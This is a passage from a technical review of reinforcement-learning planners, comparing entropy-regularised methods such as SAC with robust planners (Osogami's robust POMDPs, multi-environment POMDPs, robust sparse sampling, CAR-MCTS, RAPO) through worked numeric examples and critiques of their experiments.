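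The range of acceptable actions is ten times as wide in the bad state, which is worth an extra λ log 10 = 2.30λ in soft value. The good state's reward is higher by 2. The planner therefore prefers the bad state once λ exceeds 2/2.30 = 0.87, or 0.86 if the final reward is also discounted. The effect on the exact softmax policy is:

| λ | Chance of choosing the good state | Average reward when sampling | Reward when running the most likely choice |
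|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.95% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 43% | −0.15 | −1 |
| 2 | 22% | −0.57 | −1 |

Always taking the most likely action protected the pendulum from occasional mistakes. Here it helps at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 1 the policy is slightly more likely to choose the bad state, so taking the most likely action means choosing that state every time.

The agent avoids the good state only because acting precisely there leaves it little entropy. At λ = 1, it would miss the narrow range less than once in 100 million attempts, so the risk of mistakes gives it no reason to stay away.

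SAC made the same error in practice. Its policy is a single bell curve, and at the first decision the curve settled in the middle of the wrong half of the range, so nearly every run ended with a reward of −1. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the learning algorithm PPO without an entropy bonus, and it learned to choose the good state.

### How bad the preference can get

Zhang and colleagues prove that such traps can make the entropy-optimal policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem, while the ordinary optimal policy stays as good as before. Their construction places a new state between a chosen state and each state that can follow it:

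1. In the new state, one range of actions leads on to the original next state. A second range leads to a dead end.
2. The dead end is worse, so an ordinary agent always continues. A small extra reward makes up for the delay, and the ordinary value of the route stays the same.
3. The soft value of the new state is λ log(w₁ exp(Q₁/λ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/λ)), where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two ranges and Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of continuing and stopping.
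4. Widening the second range raises this soft value, even though the actions in it are bad. Narrowing the first range and making the dead end much worse lowers it.
5. By adjusting these numbers for each next state, we can give good actions low soft values and bad actions high ones.

Repeating the construction at every state can reverse the whole policy. It cannot separate two actions that lead to the same next state with the same reward, but a planner does not need to choose between those. Because a softmax gives every action some probability, the policy can only come arbitrarily close to the worst one.

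The earlier bound on the loss under the nominal model doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that entropy is never negative. Like the tail-risk theorem of Ashlag and colleagues, the result shows that harmful problems exist but doesn't show that they are common.

For a single decision at λ = 0.2, the failed state would need a range of acceptable actions about 5 × 10²¹ times as wide as the good state's to outweigh an advantage of 10 in return. But an agent can stay in a failed state for a long time. If it collects the extra bonus over an effective 100 steps, as with γ = 0.99, a range 1.65 times as wide is enough. The main danger is therefore a failed state in which the run continues.

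### Vehicles, drones and a legged robot

Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC and PPO on six simulated control tasks, using λ = 0.2 for SAC and five random seeds. SAC did worse in three of them:

- In the vehicle task, the agent steers a car along a curved track at speed. In one state where the car was about to leave the track, SAC steered further off it, whereas PPO braked and steered back.
- In the quadrotor task, a small drone has to follow a straight path. SAC learned this well in a simplified version that fixed two of the four rotors, but always failed when it had to control all four. PPO succeeded in the full version.
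- The quadruped task requires the agent to coordinate eight joints so that a four-legged robot can walk without falling.

To see why SAC chose poor actions, the researchers trained a second set of Q-values on the same data, without future entropy bonuses. In the vehicle and quadrotor states they examined, these plain Q-values favoured a small region of good actions, close to what PPO had learned, while the soft Q-values favoured actions that led towards failure.

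A rough calculation shows that the bonus is large enough to do this. Suppose stable flight requires the agent to keep each of the four rotors within a tenth of its range, while a falling drone can use the whole range. The falling drone then has 4 × log 10 = 9.2 more entropy per step. With λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the extra bonus could add up to 184, compared with SAC's average return of −475 in the quadrotor task.

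In the other three tasks, SAC did better than PPO. In one, the goal lies behind a wall, and moving straight towards it earns rewards until the agent gets stuck. PPO stayed stuck there, while the entropy bonus led SAC to try the open space at the wall's ends. In Acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at its elbow, both algorithms swung the arm up but only SAC learned to keep it there. SAC also learned faster and more steadily on Hopper.

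These three results concern exploration during learning, not robustness to a wrong model. At one point in the Hopper training, the plain Q-values favoured stable postures, but SAC leaned forward, a riskier movement that later led to higher rewards. In *Viability of Future Actions*, by contrast, more entropy made the same robot cautious. That study used higher temperatures and an extra penalty for falling, and examined the finished policy. Even for the same robot, the effect of the entropy bonus depends on how heavily the designer penalises failure.

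The comparison with PPO also has a weakness, because the two algorithms differ in much more than entropy. For example, SAC learns from old data stored in memory, while PPO learns only from recent runs. Comparing SAC with itself at different entropy settings would be fairer.

### Ignoring future entropy where it misleads

The researchers made such a comparison with a variant called SAC-AdaEnt. In each state, it samples several actions and compares their soft and plain Q-values. If the two sets are similar, it updates the policy with the soft values, and otherwise with the plain ones. With the plain values, the agent still gets an entropy bonus for its current choice, but the update ignores the entropy the agent could collect later.

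In the two-decision example, this would remove the error. The two options in the first choice have plain values of about 0.99 and −0.99, so at λ = 1 an exact softmax would choose the good state 88% of the time instead of 43%.

The table gives average returns and standard deviations for SAC with a fixed temperature, SAC with a temperature that adjusts itself during training, and the variant:

| Task | SAC, λ = 0.2 | SAC, self-adjusting λ | SAC-AdaEnt |
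|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The self-adjusting temperature is the same in every state, so it cannot make actions random in open space and precise near failure. It helped in the vehicle task but did worse than the fixed temperature in the quadrotor task. SAC-AdaEnt had the best average return in both tasks, but with five seeds its lead over ordinary SAC is only about 1.5 standard errors in the vehicle task and 2 in the quadrotor task. A similar change to soft Q-learning, another algorithm with an entropy bonus, also improved the average return in both tasks, which strengthens the evidence. In Acrobot and the wall task, SAC-AdaEnt did about as well as SAC.

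The similarity measure is flawed because it uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists of sampled Q-values, which depends on the size of the values as well as their order. Suppose two actions have soft values of −100 and −101 and plain values of −101 and −100. The two lists rank the actions in opposite orders, but the cosine is 0.99995, so the variant would probably keep using the soft values. Subtracting each list's average first would give a cosine of −1.

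Zhang and colleagues don't propose the variant as a practical algorithm, because comparing the Q-values properly is hard when there are many action dimensions. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Adaptive Entropy Regularization*, Fozi and Ebadzadeh (2025) instead adjust the temperature according to the variance of the agent's predicted return. Variance alone would not reveal the trap in the two-decision example, because the reward barely varies within each state.

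Comparing soft and plain values also doesn't distinguish a useful detour from a trap. Near a cliff, the soft planner prefers a longer route that has a lower plain value. A variant that switched to the plain values there would send the agent back to the edge. SAC-AdaEnt's tests had no added noise, so they don't show whether it keeps the robustness that entropy can provide.

### Telling the two cases apart

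A detour and a trap both reduce the return under the nominal model, but they have different effects when that model is wrong. By this standard, even the two-decision example is not purely a trap.

Suppose that random noise between −ε and ε disturbs the agent's second choice. If the agent aims for the middle of the narrow range and ε is greater than 0.1, it succeeds with probability 0.1/ε. The good state is then worth

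1 − 21(1 − 0.1/ε).

This falls below −1 when ε exceeds about 0.11. At ε = 0.2 the good state is worth −9.5, so the agent that chose the bad state at λ = 1 gains 8.5 under mismatch, compared with a loss of 2 when the model is right. However, the bonus does not depend on the penalty for missing the narrow range. If that penalty were 2,000 instead of 20, the soft value of the good state would still be −0.61, but even slightly too much noise would be disastrous.

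A designer can test a task before relying on the entropy bonus:

1. **Estimate the pull of failure.** Compare how many actions are acceptable in a failed state and on the successful route. The extra bonus is roughly λ times the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by the effective number of steps the agent would stay in the failed state. If this exceeds the return lost by failing, the planner may seek failure.
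2. **Find the changed decisions.** Compute an ordinary plan and an entropy-regularised plan from the same nominal model, and list the states where their most likely actions differ. An agent that runs the mode can gain or lose only through these differences.
3. **Try both actions under plausible errors.** Add the slips, noise or changes in mass that the robot might meet, and compare the returns. If the entropy-regularised choice does better under some of them, the designer can weigh that gain against the loss under the nominal model. If it does worse under all of them, the bonus is only drawing the agent towards failure.

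On the unfenced cliff, a path one row higher passes the third step if noise sometimes pushes the agent downwards. Steering a car further off its track would probably fail that step, because doing so is a mistake whether the tyres grip better or worse than expected.

Delecki and colleagues' grid world resembles the cliff. Entering a failure cell ends the run, so the agent collects no further bonus. The agent can also reach the goal by a longer path. If the narrow passage were the only way through and failed runs continued, the same bonus could make the agent avoid the goal altogether.

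A task's need for precision does not, by itself, reliably predict that entropy regularisation will invite failure. Inserting a peg into a hole is a precise task, yet Eysenbach and Levine's entropy-regularised agent did better than the ordinary one when the hole moved. Ending the run at failure, or adding a penalty that grows with λ, makes failed states less attractive to the agent. But if the only successful route is narrow, these measures can lead the agent to stand still, as some of the Hopper agents did, and the designer then has to lower the temperature.

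## Planners that are told the model may be wrong

A designer who expects slips can include them in an uncertainty set and use a robust planner, rather than rely on an entropy bonus to protect against them.

### The robust backup

The robust Bellman backup adds one minimisation to the ordinary one:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ min Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′)], with the minimum over all T in the uncertainty set

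A common set contains every distribution within a total-variation distance ρ of the nominal one. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. To find the worst case, the planner moves up to ρ of probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. For example, suppose an action leads to states worth 1, 0.5 and 0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected value is 0.75. With ρ = 0.2, the worst-case probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 0.55.

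Each action's value drops by a different amount in its worst case, so the robust backup can change which action ranks first. A softmax over nominal values keeps the actions in the order of those values.

### A set that leaves out the slip

Some uncertainty sets allow only next states that are possible under the nominal model. If the nominal model has no slips, no model in such a set has them, however large the set's radius.

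Suppose the agent is ten moves from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.95. Its current cell is worth 0.60, the next cell 0.63 and a failure cell −1. The radius is 0.2:

| Nominal slip probability | States that may receive probability | Slip probabilities in the set | Worst expected value of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Those possible under the nominal model | 0 only | 0.630 |
| 0.1 | Those possible under the nominal model | 0 to 0.3 | 0.621 |
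| 0 | The intended cell and the current cell | 0 to 0.2 | 0.624 |
| 0 | Any cell | 0 to 0.2 | 0.304 |

In the first row, the set contains a single model, so the robust planner is an ordinary planner. A true slip probability of 0.2 is within the radius, but the rule about possible states excludes it. With a nominal slip probability of 0.1, the same radius covers every slip probability up to 0.3.

Removing the rule altogether creates a different problem, shown in the last row. The worst model there puts none of its 0.2 on a slip, because it can move the agent directly to a failure cell from anywhere on the grid. The third row is the right description for a robot with poor grip, and the designer has to specify it explicitly.

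### Robust planning with beliefs

Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, extended the robust backup to agents that cannot see the state. An imagined adversary knows the agent's belief and action, and chooses the worst joint probabilities p(s′, o | s) of next states and observations. The robust value is

V(b) = maxₐ min Σₛ b(s)[R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′,ₒ p(s′, o | s)V(b′)],

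where the next belief b′ also depends on p.

Point-based planners store values as alpha vectors, which only works if the value function is convex in the belief. It isn't obvious that the robust value function is, since the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex. Osogami proves it for convex uncertainty sets:

1. For fixed probabilities and a fixed plan after each observation, the return is linear in the belief.
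2. A minimax theorem allows the agent and the adversary to swap the order of their choices. The agent commits to a mixture of stored plans for each observation, and the adversary then picks the worst probabilities separately for each state.
3. Each mixture still gives a linear function of the belief. The best of these functions at each belief forms a convex curve.

The robust version of PBVI's backup follows the same logic. At each belief point, it finds the worst probabilities in the allowed set for each action, given that the agent will respond to every observation with its best stored vector. It builds a vector for each action from those probabilities and keeps the best action's vector. If linear inequalities describe the set, each search is a linear program.

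In Osogami's example of such a set, each probability can range from zero to a fixed multiple of its nominal value. If the nominal slip probability is 0.1 and the multiple is 3, the slip probability can be anything up to 0.3. A slip probability that is nominally zero stays at zero whatever the multiple.

The agent also updates its belief with the worst-case probabilities, so the same evidence can lead to different beliefs depending on the rewards. In the earlier example, the robot tries to move from cell A to cell B, and a sensor with 80% accuracy then reports "A". Suppose the slip probability is between 0 and 0.3. If slipping is bad for the robot, the worst case is 0.3 and the robot gives A a probability of 0.63. If slipping is good for it, the worst case is 0 and the robot is certain that it is in B. A robust belief is therefore a poor estimate of where the robot is, although it is part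 of a cautious plan.

Osogami tested the method on Heaven and Hell, in which an agent chooses between a good and a bad destination and can first walk to a sign that is sometimes wrong. The sign's nominal error rate was 10%, and the uncertainty set allowed that rate to rise by a constant factor. The planner took 24 seconds to find a robust policy. The test covered observation error, so it provides little evidence about slips.

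### One unknown model for the whole run

Osogami's adversary can choose new probabilities at every step. But a robot's grip is usually good or bad for a whole run, and a planner that ignores this prepares for slips that always come at the worst moment. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) instead give the planner a finite list of models, one of which holds throughout the run. The planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across the list.

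They turn this into an almost ordinary POMDP by making the model part of the hidden state. For slips, each state would be a pair such as "cell 4, slip probability 0.3". The second part never changes, and only the starting probabilities of the models are unknown. Their algorithm, AB-HSVI, finds the worst ones as it goes:

1. Start with a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief.
2. Use a linear program to find the starting probabilities at which the lower bound is lowest.
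3. Search forward from there with HSVI, a point-based planner that tightens both bounds.
4. Repeat until the bounds at the worst starting probabilities are close enough.
5. Solve a second linear program for the probabilities with which the agent should draw one of its stored plans at the start.

The agent may have to randomise in step 5. Bovy and colleagues give a one-step example, much like Grand-Clément's, in which the only optimal policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The linear program computes the action probabilities from the differences between the models, and the designer does not have to choose a temperature.

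A list of slip probabilities would also help with the impossible observations in Delecki and colleagues' grid world, because these observations would rule out only the no-slip model.

Bovy and colleagues' main test used RockSample, with models that differed in which rocks were good. They compared the robust policy with policies planned for a single model:

| Grid and models | Return when planned for the right model | Return when planned for a wrong model | Robust return | Time, all models separately | Time, robust |
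|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, two models | 16.3 to 17.7 | −1.4 to −0.8 | 15.6 | 20 s | 42 s |
| 3 × 3, four models | 17.2 to 18.1 | −1.4 to −0.5 | 14.4 | 44 s | 2,841 s |
| 6 × 6, two models | 14.8 to 16.0 | −2.0 to −1.5 | 14.1 | 403 s | 1,008 s |

The robust return is a minimum over the models, so the loss under any one of them is at most the difference between the robust return and the second column. This difference is up to 2.1 with two models on the small grid and up to 3.7 with four. When the assumed model is wrong, the gain is about 15 or more in every row.

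These gains are measured against a weak baseline. The baseline agent plans for a single model and so is certain which rocks are good, although it has a sensor that could check them. The standard version of RockSample already starts the agent with an uncertain belief about the rocks. The comparison omits an ordinary planner that gives each model equal probability. Such a planner would also use the sensor, and might come close to the robust return without any adversary.

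Computing time is the main obstacle. With six models on a 3 × 3 grid, AB-HSVI reached a value of 11.4 after an hour, but its upper bound was still 12.7 higher. Transition errors seem harder to plan for than observation errors. In one set of bird-conservation problems, experts disagree about how the bird population changes or how reliable the counts are. AB-HSVI finished within an hour on five of seven problems when only the observations were uncertain, and on two of seven when only the transitions were.

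### Robust planning one decision at a time

An online planner computes only the next action and plans again after each step. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, developed robust sparse sampling (RSS) for agents that can see the state. It adapts an older method called sparse sampling:

1. For each action, draw C next states from the nominal model.
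2. Estimate the value of each one by repeating the procedure from there, down to a depth of H.
3. Combine the C values into a worst-case average instead of an ordinary one.
4. Take the action with the highest result.

The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball that may include any state. Shazman and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative and that there is a fail state worth zero, which the agent can never leave. Step 3 then computes

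max over η of [(1 − ρ)η − (1/C) Σᵢ max(0, η − Vᵢ)].

This means the planner counts the best fraction ρ of the sampled outcomes as zero. With 50 samples and ρ = 0.2, it counts the best ten as zero.

If the nominal moves are deterministic, all the samples for an action are the same, and the worst-case average is (1 − ρ) times their value. Applying this everywhere is the same as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ρ), here from 0.95 to 0.76. A lower discount factor favours shorter routes. The planner would choose the short route past the failure cells at least as readily as before, because its model of error makes every cell equally dangerous.

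Shazman and colleagues avoid this by using the robust average only where they know the model to be unreliable. In FrozenLake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, the agent's moves really go in the intended direction 40% of the time and sideways otherwise. Next to holes, the planner's model raises the 40% by ρ. Each return is an average over 1,000 runs, with a standard error of about 0.01:

| ρ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
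|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Sparse sampling | 0.172 | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Sparse sampling with the true model returned 0.249. RSS recovers 38% of the loss caused by the wrong model at ρ = 0.2. At ρ = 0.1, the difference could be due to chance.

The last column directly tests outcomes with zero nominal probability. At ρ = 0.6, moves beside holes always succeed in the planner's model, but RSS does better because its set includes the possibility that they fail. It also helped considerably that the planner was told where its model was wrong and by how much.

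In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the model's noise level was too low in a narrow zone. RSS's return stayed steady as the true noise grew, but at the lowest true noise levels it was worse than the ordinary planner's. Even those levels were well above the model's, so the gap could be larger with a correct model.

RSS needs slightly more computation per action than sparse sampling because it sorts the sampled values. The bigger problem for both methods is the number of sampled paths. With four actions, 50 samples and a depth of three, each decision requires (4 × 50)³ = 8 million paths.

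### Robust tree search

*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) reduces this computation with a method called CAR-MCTS. It builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a limited number of futures and concentrates on the promising ones. A robust planner must also consider bad outcomes that the simulations may have missed, so CAR-MCTS groups all unsampled next states into one and computes two values for each action. The lower value assumes that unsampled futures earn the smallest possible reward at every step, and the upper value assumes the largest.

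For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 0.8 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 0.2 with probability 0.3. The simulations have not sampled the remaining 0.1, which could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The radius is 0.2. If the unsampled part is worth 0, the worst model moves 0.2 of the probability to it from the state worth 0.8, and the action is worth 0.38. If the unsampled part is worth 1, the worst model moves 0.1 from it and 0.1 from the state worth 0.8 to the state worth 0.2, and the action is worth 0.50. The robust value therefore lies between 0.38 and 0.50.

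The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. From the current state, follow the actions with the highest upper bounds and sample each next state from the nominal model.
2. Add any new states to the tree.
3. Recompute the bounds along the path, with the worst model in the set at each step.
4. Drop any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.
5. Stop if one action at the root has a lower bound above all the other upper bounds.

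If the simulations run out first, the planner takes the action with the highest estimated robust value. The bounds hold with certainty, whereas RSS's guarantee holds with high probability. They apply to the value up to the planning depth under the worst model in the set, so they don't protect the agent if the true model is outside the set.

Massas and Indelman used a 16 × 16 version of Frozen Lake in their tests. Unlike a slip in Delecki and colleagues' grid, a slip here moves the agent to a random position up to eight cells away in any direction, or to the edge if that position is outside the grid. Away from the edges, the agent can never stay where it is. The uncertainty set includes only models that follow this rule, so a robot that sometimes failed to move would be outside the set at any radius.

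In the main test, the true slip probability was 0.05, and the planners assumed values from 0.01 to 0.6. They looked 2, 5 or 11 steps ahead. At a depth of 11, CAR-MCTS kept a nearly maximal return up to an assumed slip probability of 0.5, while returns fell sharply for UCT (an ordinary tree search) and Robust Power UCT (an earlier robust one). RSS was too slow to run at this depth. Each result is an average over only 20 runs, but a separate test of success rates, with 500 runs per setting, supports the ranking.

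In most of the main test, the planner assumes a higher slip probability than the true one, the opposite of the error in Delecki and colleagues' experiment. This makes the result harder to explain than it looks. At an assumed slip probability of 0.3, the set needs a radius of 0.25 to include the true model. It then also includes a slip probability of 0.55, and the robust planner plans for models at least that bad. The true model lies at the low-slip end of the set, so planning for the worst case moves the agent further from it.

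The robust policy may still do well because a plan for a very slippery grid also works on a less slippery one. But at least part of the advantage probably comes from better search. When Massas and Indelman shortened the slips from eight cells to one, several of the other planners improved substantially while CAR-MCTS hardly changed. Shorter slips leave fewer possible next states, so a planner can more easily find the best action with few simulations. RSS, which is also robust, often did no better than UCT despite using 10 to 73 times as many samples. Running CAR-MCTS with a radius of zero would separate the benefit of its search from that of its uncertainty set.

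CAR-MCTS also deteriorates when the assumed slip probability reaches 0.6. Massas and Indelman attribute this to the size of the set of models, and a short calculation suggests why it happens at 0.6. Choosing a direction adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the probability of the cell in that direction. The radius is 0.54, which is large enough to cancel this increase, so the set includes models in which the agent's choice has no effect. At an assumed slip probability of 0.5, the choice adds 0.5 and the radius is 0.44, so the agent keeps some control under every model in the set.

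The tests with 500 runs used a planning depth of three and varied the true slip probability from 0.01 to 0.3, including cases in which the agent slipped much more often than the planner assumed. Success rates fell for every method as the grid became more slippery, but CAR-MCTS had the highest or nearly the highest rate throughout. On a 4 × 4 grid, it also chose the best action under the true model more often than the other methods in almost every setting.

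These tests cannot show how much robustness reduces performance when the model is right. Massas and Indelman set the radius to the smallest value that includes the true model, so with a correct model the radius is zero and the robust planner becomes an ordinary one. In practice, a designer has to choose the radius before knowing the model's error, and loses performance to robustness even if the model is correct. Delecki and colleagues gave the entropy bonus a similar advantage by choosing the best of 30 temperatures.

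CAR-MCTS needs little computing time. With 80 simulations, it took 5 to 6 milliseconds per decision on grids from 100 to over a million cells. Robust Power UCT, which considers every state in each backup, rose from 2 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds. In a separate test of planning depth, RSS reached the limit of 20 seconds per decision at depth six. With 500 or 1,000 simulations, CAR-MCTS could prove that its chosen action was the best robust action in nearly all decisions over much of the tested range.

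### Using an entropy bonus and an uncertainty set together

An entropy bonus and an uncertainty set can be part of the same backup. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, were motivated by the problem that softmax policies are themselves "sensitive with respect to the state transition probabilities". They replace each nominal Q-value with a worst-case one:

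Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ min Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

They prove that if the adversary can choose the error for each action separately, repeating this backup converges to a single solution and the softmax over these Q-values is the optimal policy. If the errors of different actions in a state are linked, the planner has to solve a convex problem in each state instead.

The earlier choice between a short route, a long route and a failure cell shows what the combination does. Suppose the set contains slip probabilities from 0 to 0.3, so the short route's worst-case value is 0.365:

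| Planner | Return if the model is right | Return at a slip probability of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.950 | 0.365 |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.3 | 0.892 | 0.528 |
| Robust | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Robust with an entropy bonus, λ = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.714 |

The robust values rank the long route first, and the entropy bonus then moves some probability back to the short one. This makes the planner less robust, lowering its worst-case return by 0.086 while raising its nominal return by 0.025. In problems with several steps, the adversary minimises future entropy bonuses as well as rewards, so the worst model for the soft value may not be the worst one for the return.

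*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) combines robustness to a wrong model with an entropy term and tests the combination on simulated robots. The entropy term penalises differences from the previous version of the policy, so it is zero once the policy stops changing, however random the policy is. It steadies learning but does not reward random actions as ERPBVI does.

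The uncertainty set has three altered simulators, such as Cartpole with three different pole lengths. The agent acts in the nominal simulator. For each update, it computes the next state in each altered simulator and learns from the lowest of the three states' values. A milder version learns from their average.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the agents on three further alterations in each of nine tasks, with five training runs per method. Both versions did better than the same algorithm with only the entropy term. The ordinary agent still did worse when given many more samples. Adding the entropy term to the robust agent helped significantly in some cases and otherwise made little difference. These results suggest that the robustness comes from the uncertainty set, at least when the designer knows which properties will change.

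### A temperature for the adversary

A recent method has a temperature that does something quite different from λ. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a set of models within a KL divergence ε of the nominal one. KL divergence measures how surprising outcomes from one distribution would be to someone who expected the other. The worst-case value of the next state is then

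max over η of [−(1/η) log E(exp(−ηV)) − ε/η],

where E is an average over next states under the nominal model. The worst model multiplies the probability of each next state by exp(−ηV) and rescales the results to sum to one. States with low values become more likely as η grows.

This formula resembles the soft value, but its exponentials have the opposite sign and apply to outcomes the agent doesn't control. A larger η makes the agent plan for worse outcomes, and the formula doesn't reward random actions.

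Suppose crossing the plank is worth 0.95, slipping is worth −1 and the nominal slip probability is 0.1. At η = 0.69, the worst model has a slip probability of 0.3, which needs a budget ε of 0.15. The formula gives a value of 0.365, the same as the direct calculation. With a nominal slip probability of 0.01, reaching 0.3 needs a budget of 0.78. If the nominal slip probability is zero, no η can raise it, because zero times any weight is zero.

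Kim and Sreenath's algorithm, RAPO, applies the idea twice:

1. Collect runs in the nominal simulator.
2. Sample next states from a group of simulators with different physical properties.
3. Use a neural network to predict η for the current state, and compute the worst-case value.
4. Update the policy with PPO.
5. Give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly, in proportion to exp(−βh), where h is the average value there.

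On the simulated robot Walker2d, RAPO earned about as much as plain PPO when mass, friction and other properties were within 20% of their nominal values. It kept high returns at changes of up to 50%, where PPO's collapsed. In a harder task, a drone had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path:

| Method | Error in familiar conditions | Error with a heavier load and longer cable | Crashes |
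|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with randomised simulators | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The loss in familiar conditions is only 0.1 cm. The errors leave out runs that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed often look more accurate. Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes for the crash rates. If that is the total for each method, seeing no crashes is consistent with a true crash rate of up to 14%. RAPO needs more computation per step than PPO because it runs several simulators.

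### What the designer has to know

Robust planners ask for more information than an entropy bonus and give more specific guarantees in return:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERPBVI | A temperature | None for a wrong model | No search for a worst model |
| Osogami | A convex set of probabilities | Worst-case value, if solved exactly | An optimisation for each belief point and action |
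| Bovy and colleagues | A list of complete models | Worst-case value over the list, within a known gap | 2 to 65 times as long as solving each model alone |
| Shazman and colleagues | A radius and the unreliable states | Worst-case value, with high probability | Exponential in planning depth |
| Massas and Indelman | A radius and the possible outcomes | Certain bounds on the worst-case value | Milliseconds per decision |

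A robust planner is more conservative when its adversary has more freedom. For a robot with poor grip, Bovy and colleagues' fixed list is the least pessimistic of the robust methods in the table, because the adversary must keep one slip probability for the whole run. The others let the worst case change from step to step.

Delecki and colleagues did not test a robust planner on their grid, and Bovy and colleagues tested neither an entropy bonus nor slips, so their results don't allow a direct comparison. The passage from the grid world can at least provide a small one. The agent has to move four cells to the right, cannot see its position and fails if it turns too early. A robust planner with slip probabilities from 0 to 0.3 in its set would try to move right nine times. The table gives expected returns with γ = 0.95, counted from the fourth move and leaving out slips after the turn:

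| Planner | No slips | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, assumes no slips | 0.60 | 0.07 | −0.58 | −0.85 |
| Softmax at λ = 0.02, assumes no slips | 0.59 | 0.14 | −0.48 | −0.80 |
| Ordinary, assumes a slip probability of 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.38 |
| Robust, for slip probabilities up to 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The entropy bonus barely lowers performance here and raises it by 0.09 at a slip probability of 0.3. The robust planner loses 0.14 without slips and gains 1.01 with them.

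The robust planner is not always the better choice. If the slip probability is either 0 or 0.3, and the designer thinks 0.3 has a 20% chance, the ordinary planner that assumes 0.1 has the highest average return, at 0.47. The robust planner averages 0.46 and the softmax policy 0.38. If the designer puts the chance of 0.3 above 24%, the robust planner has the highest average return of the four.
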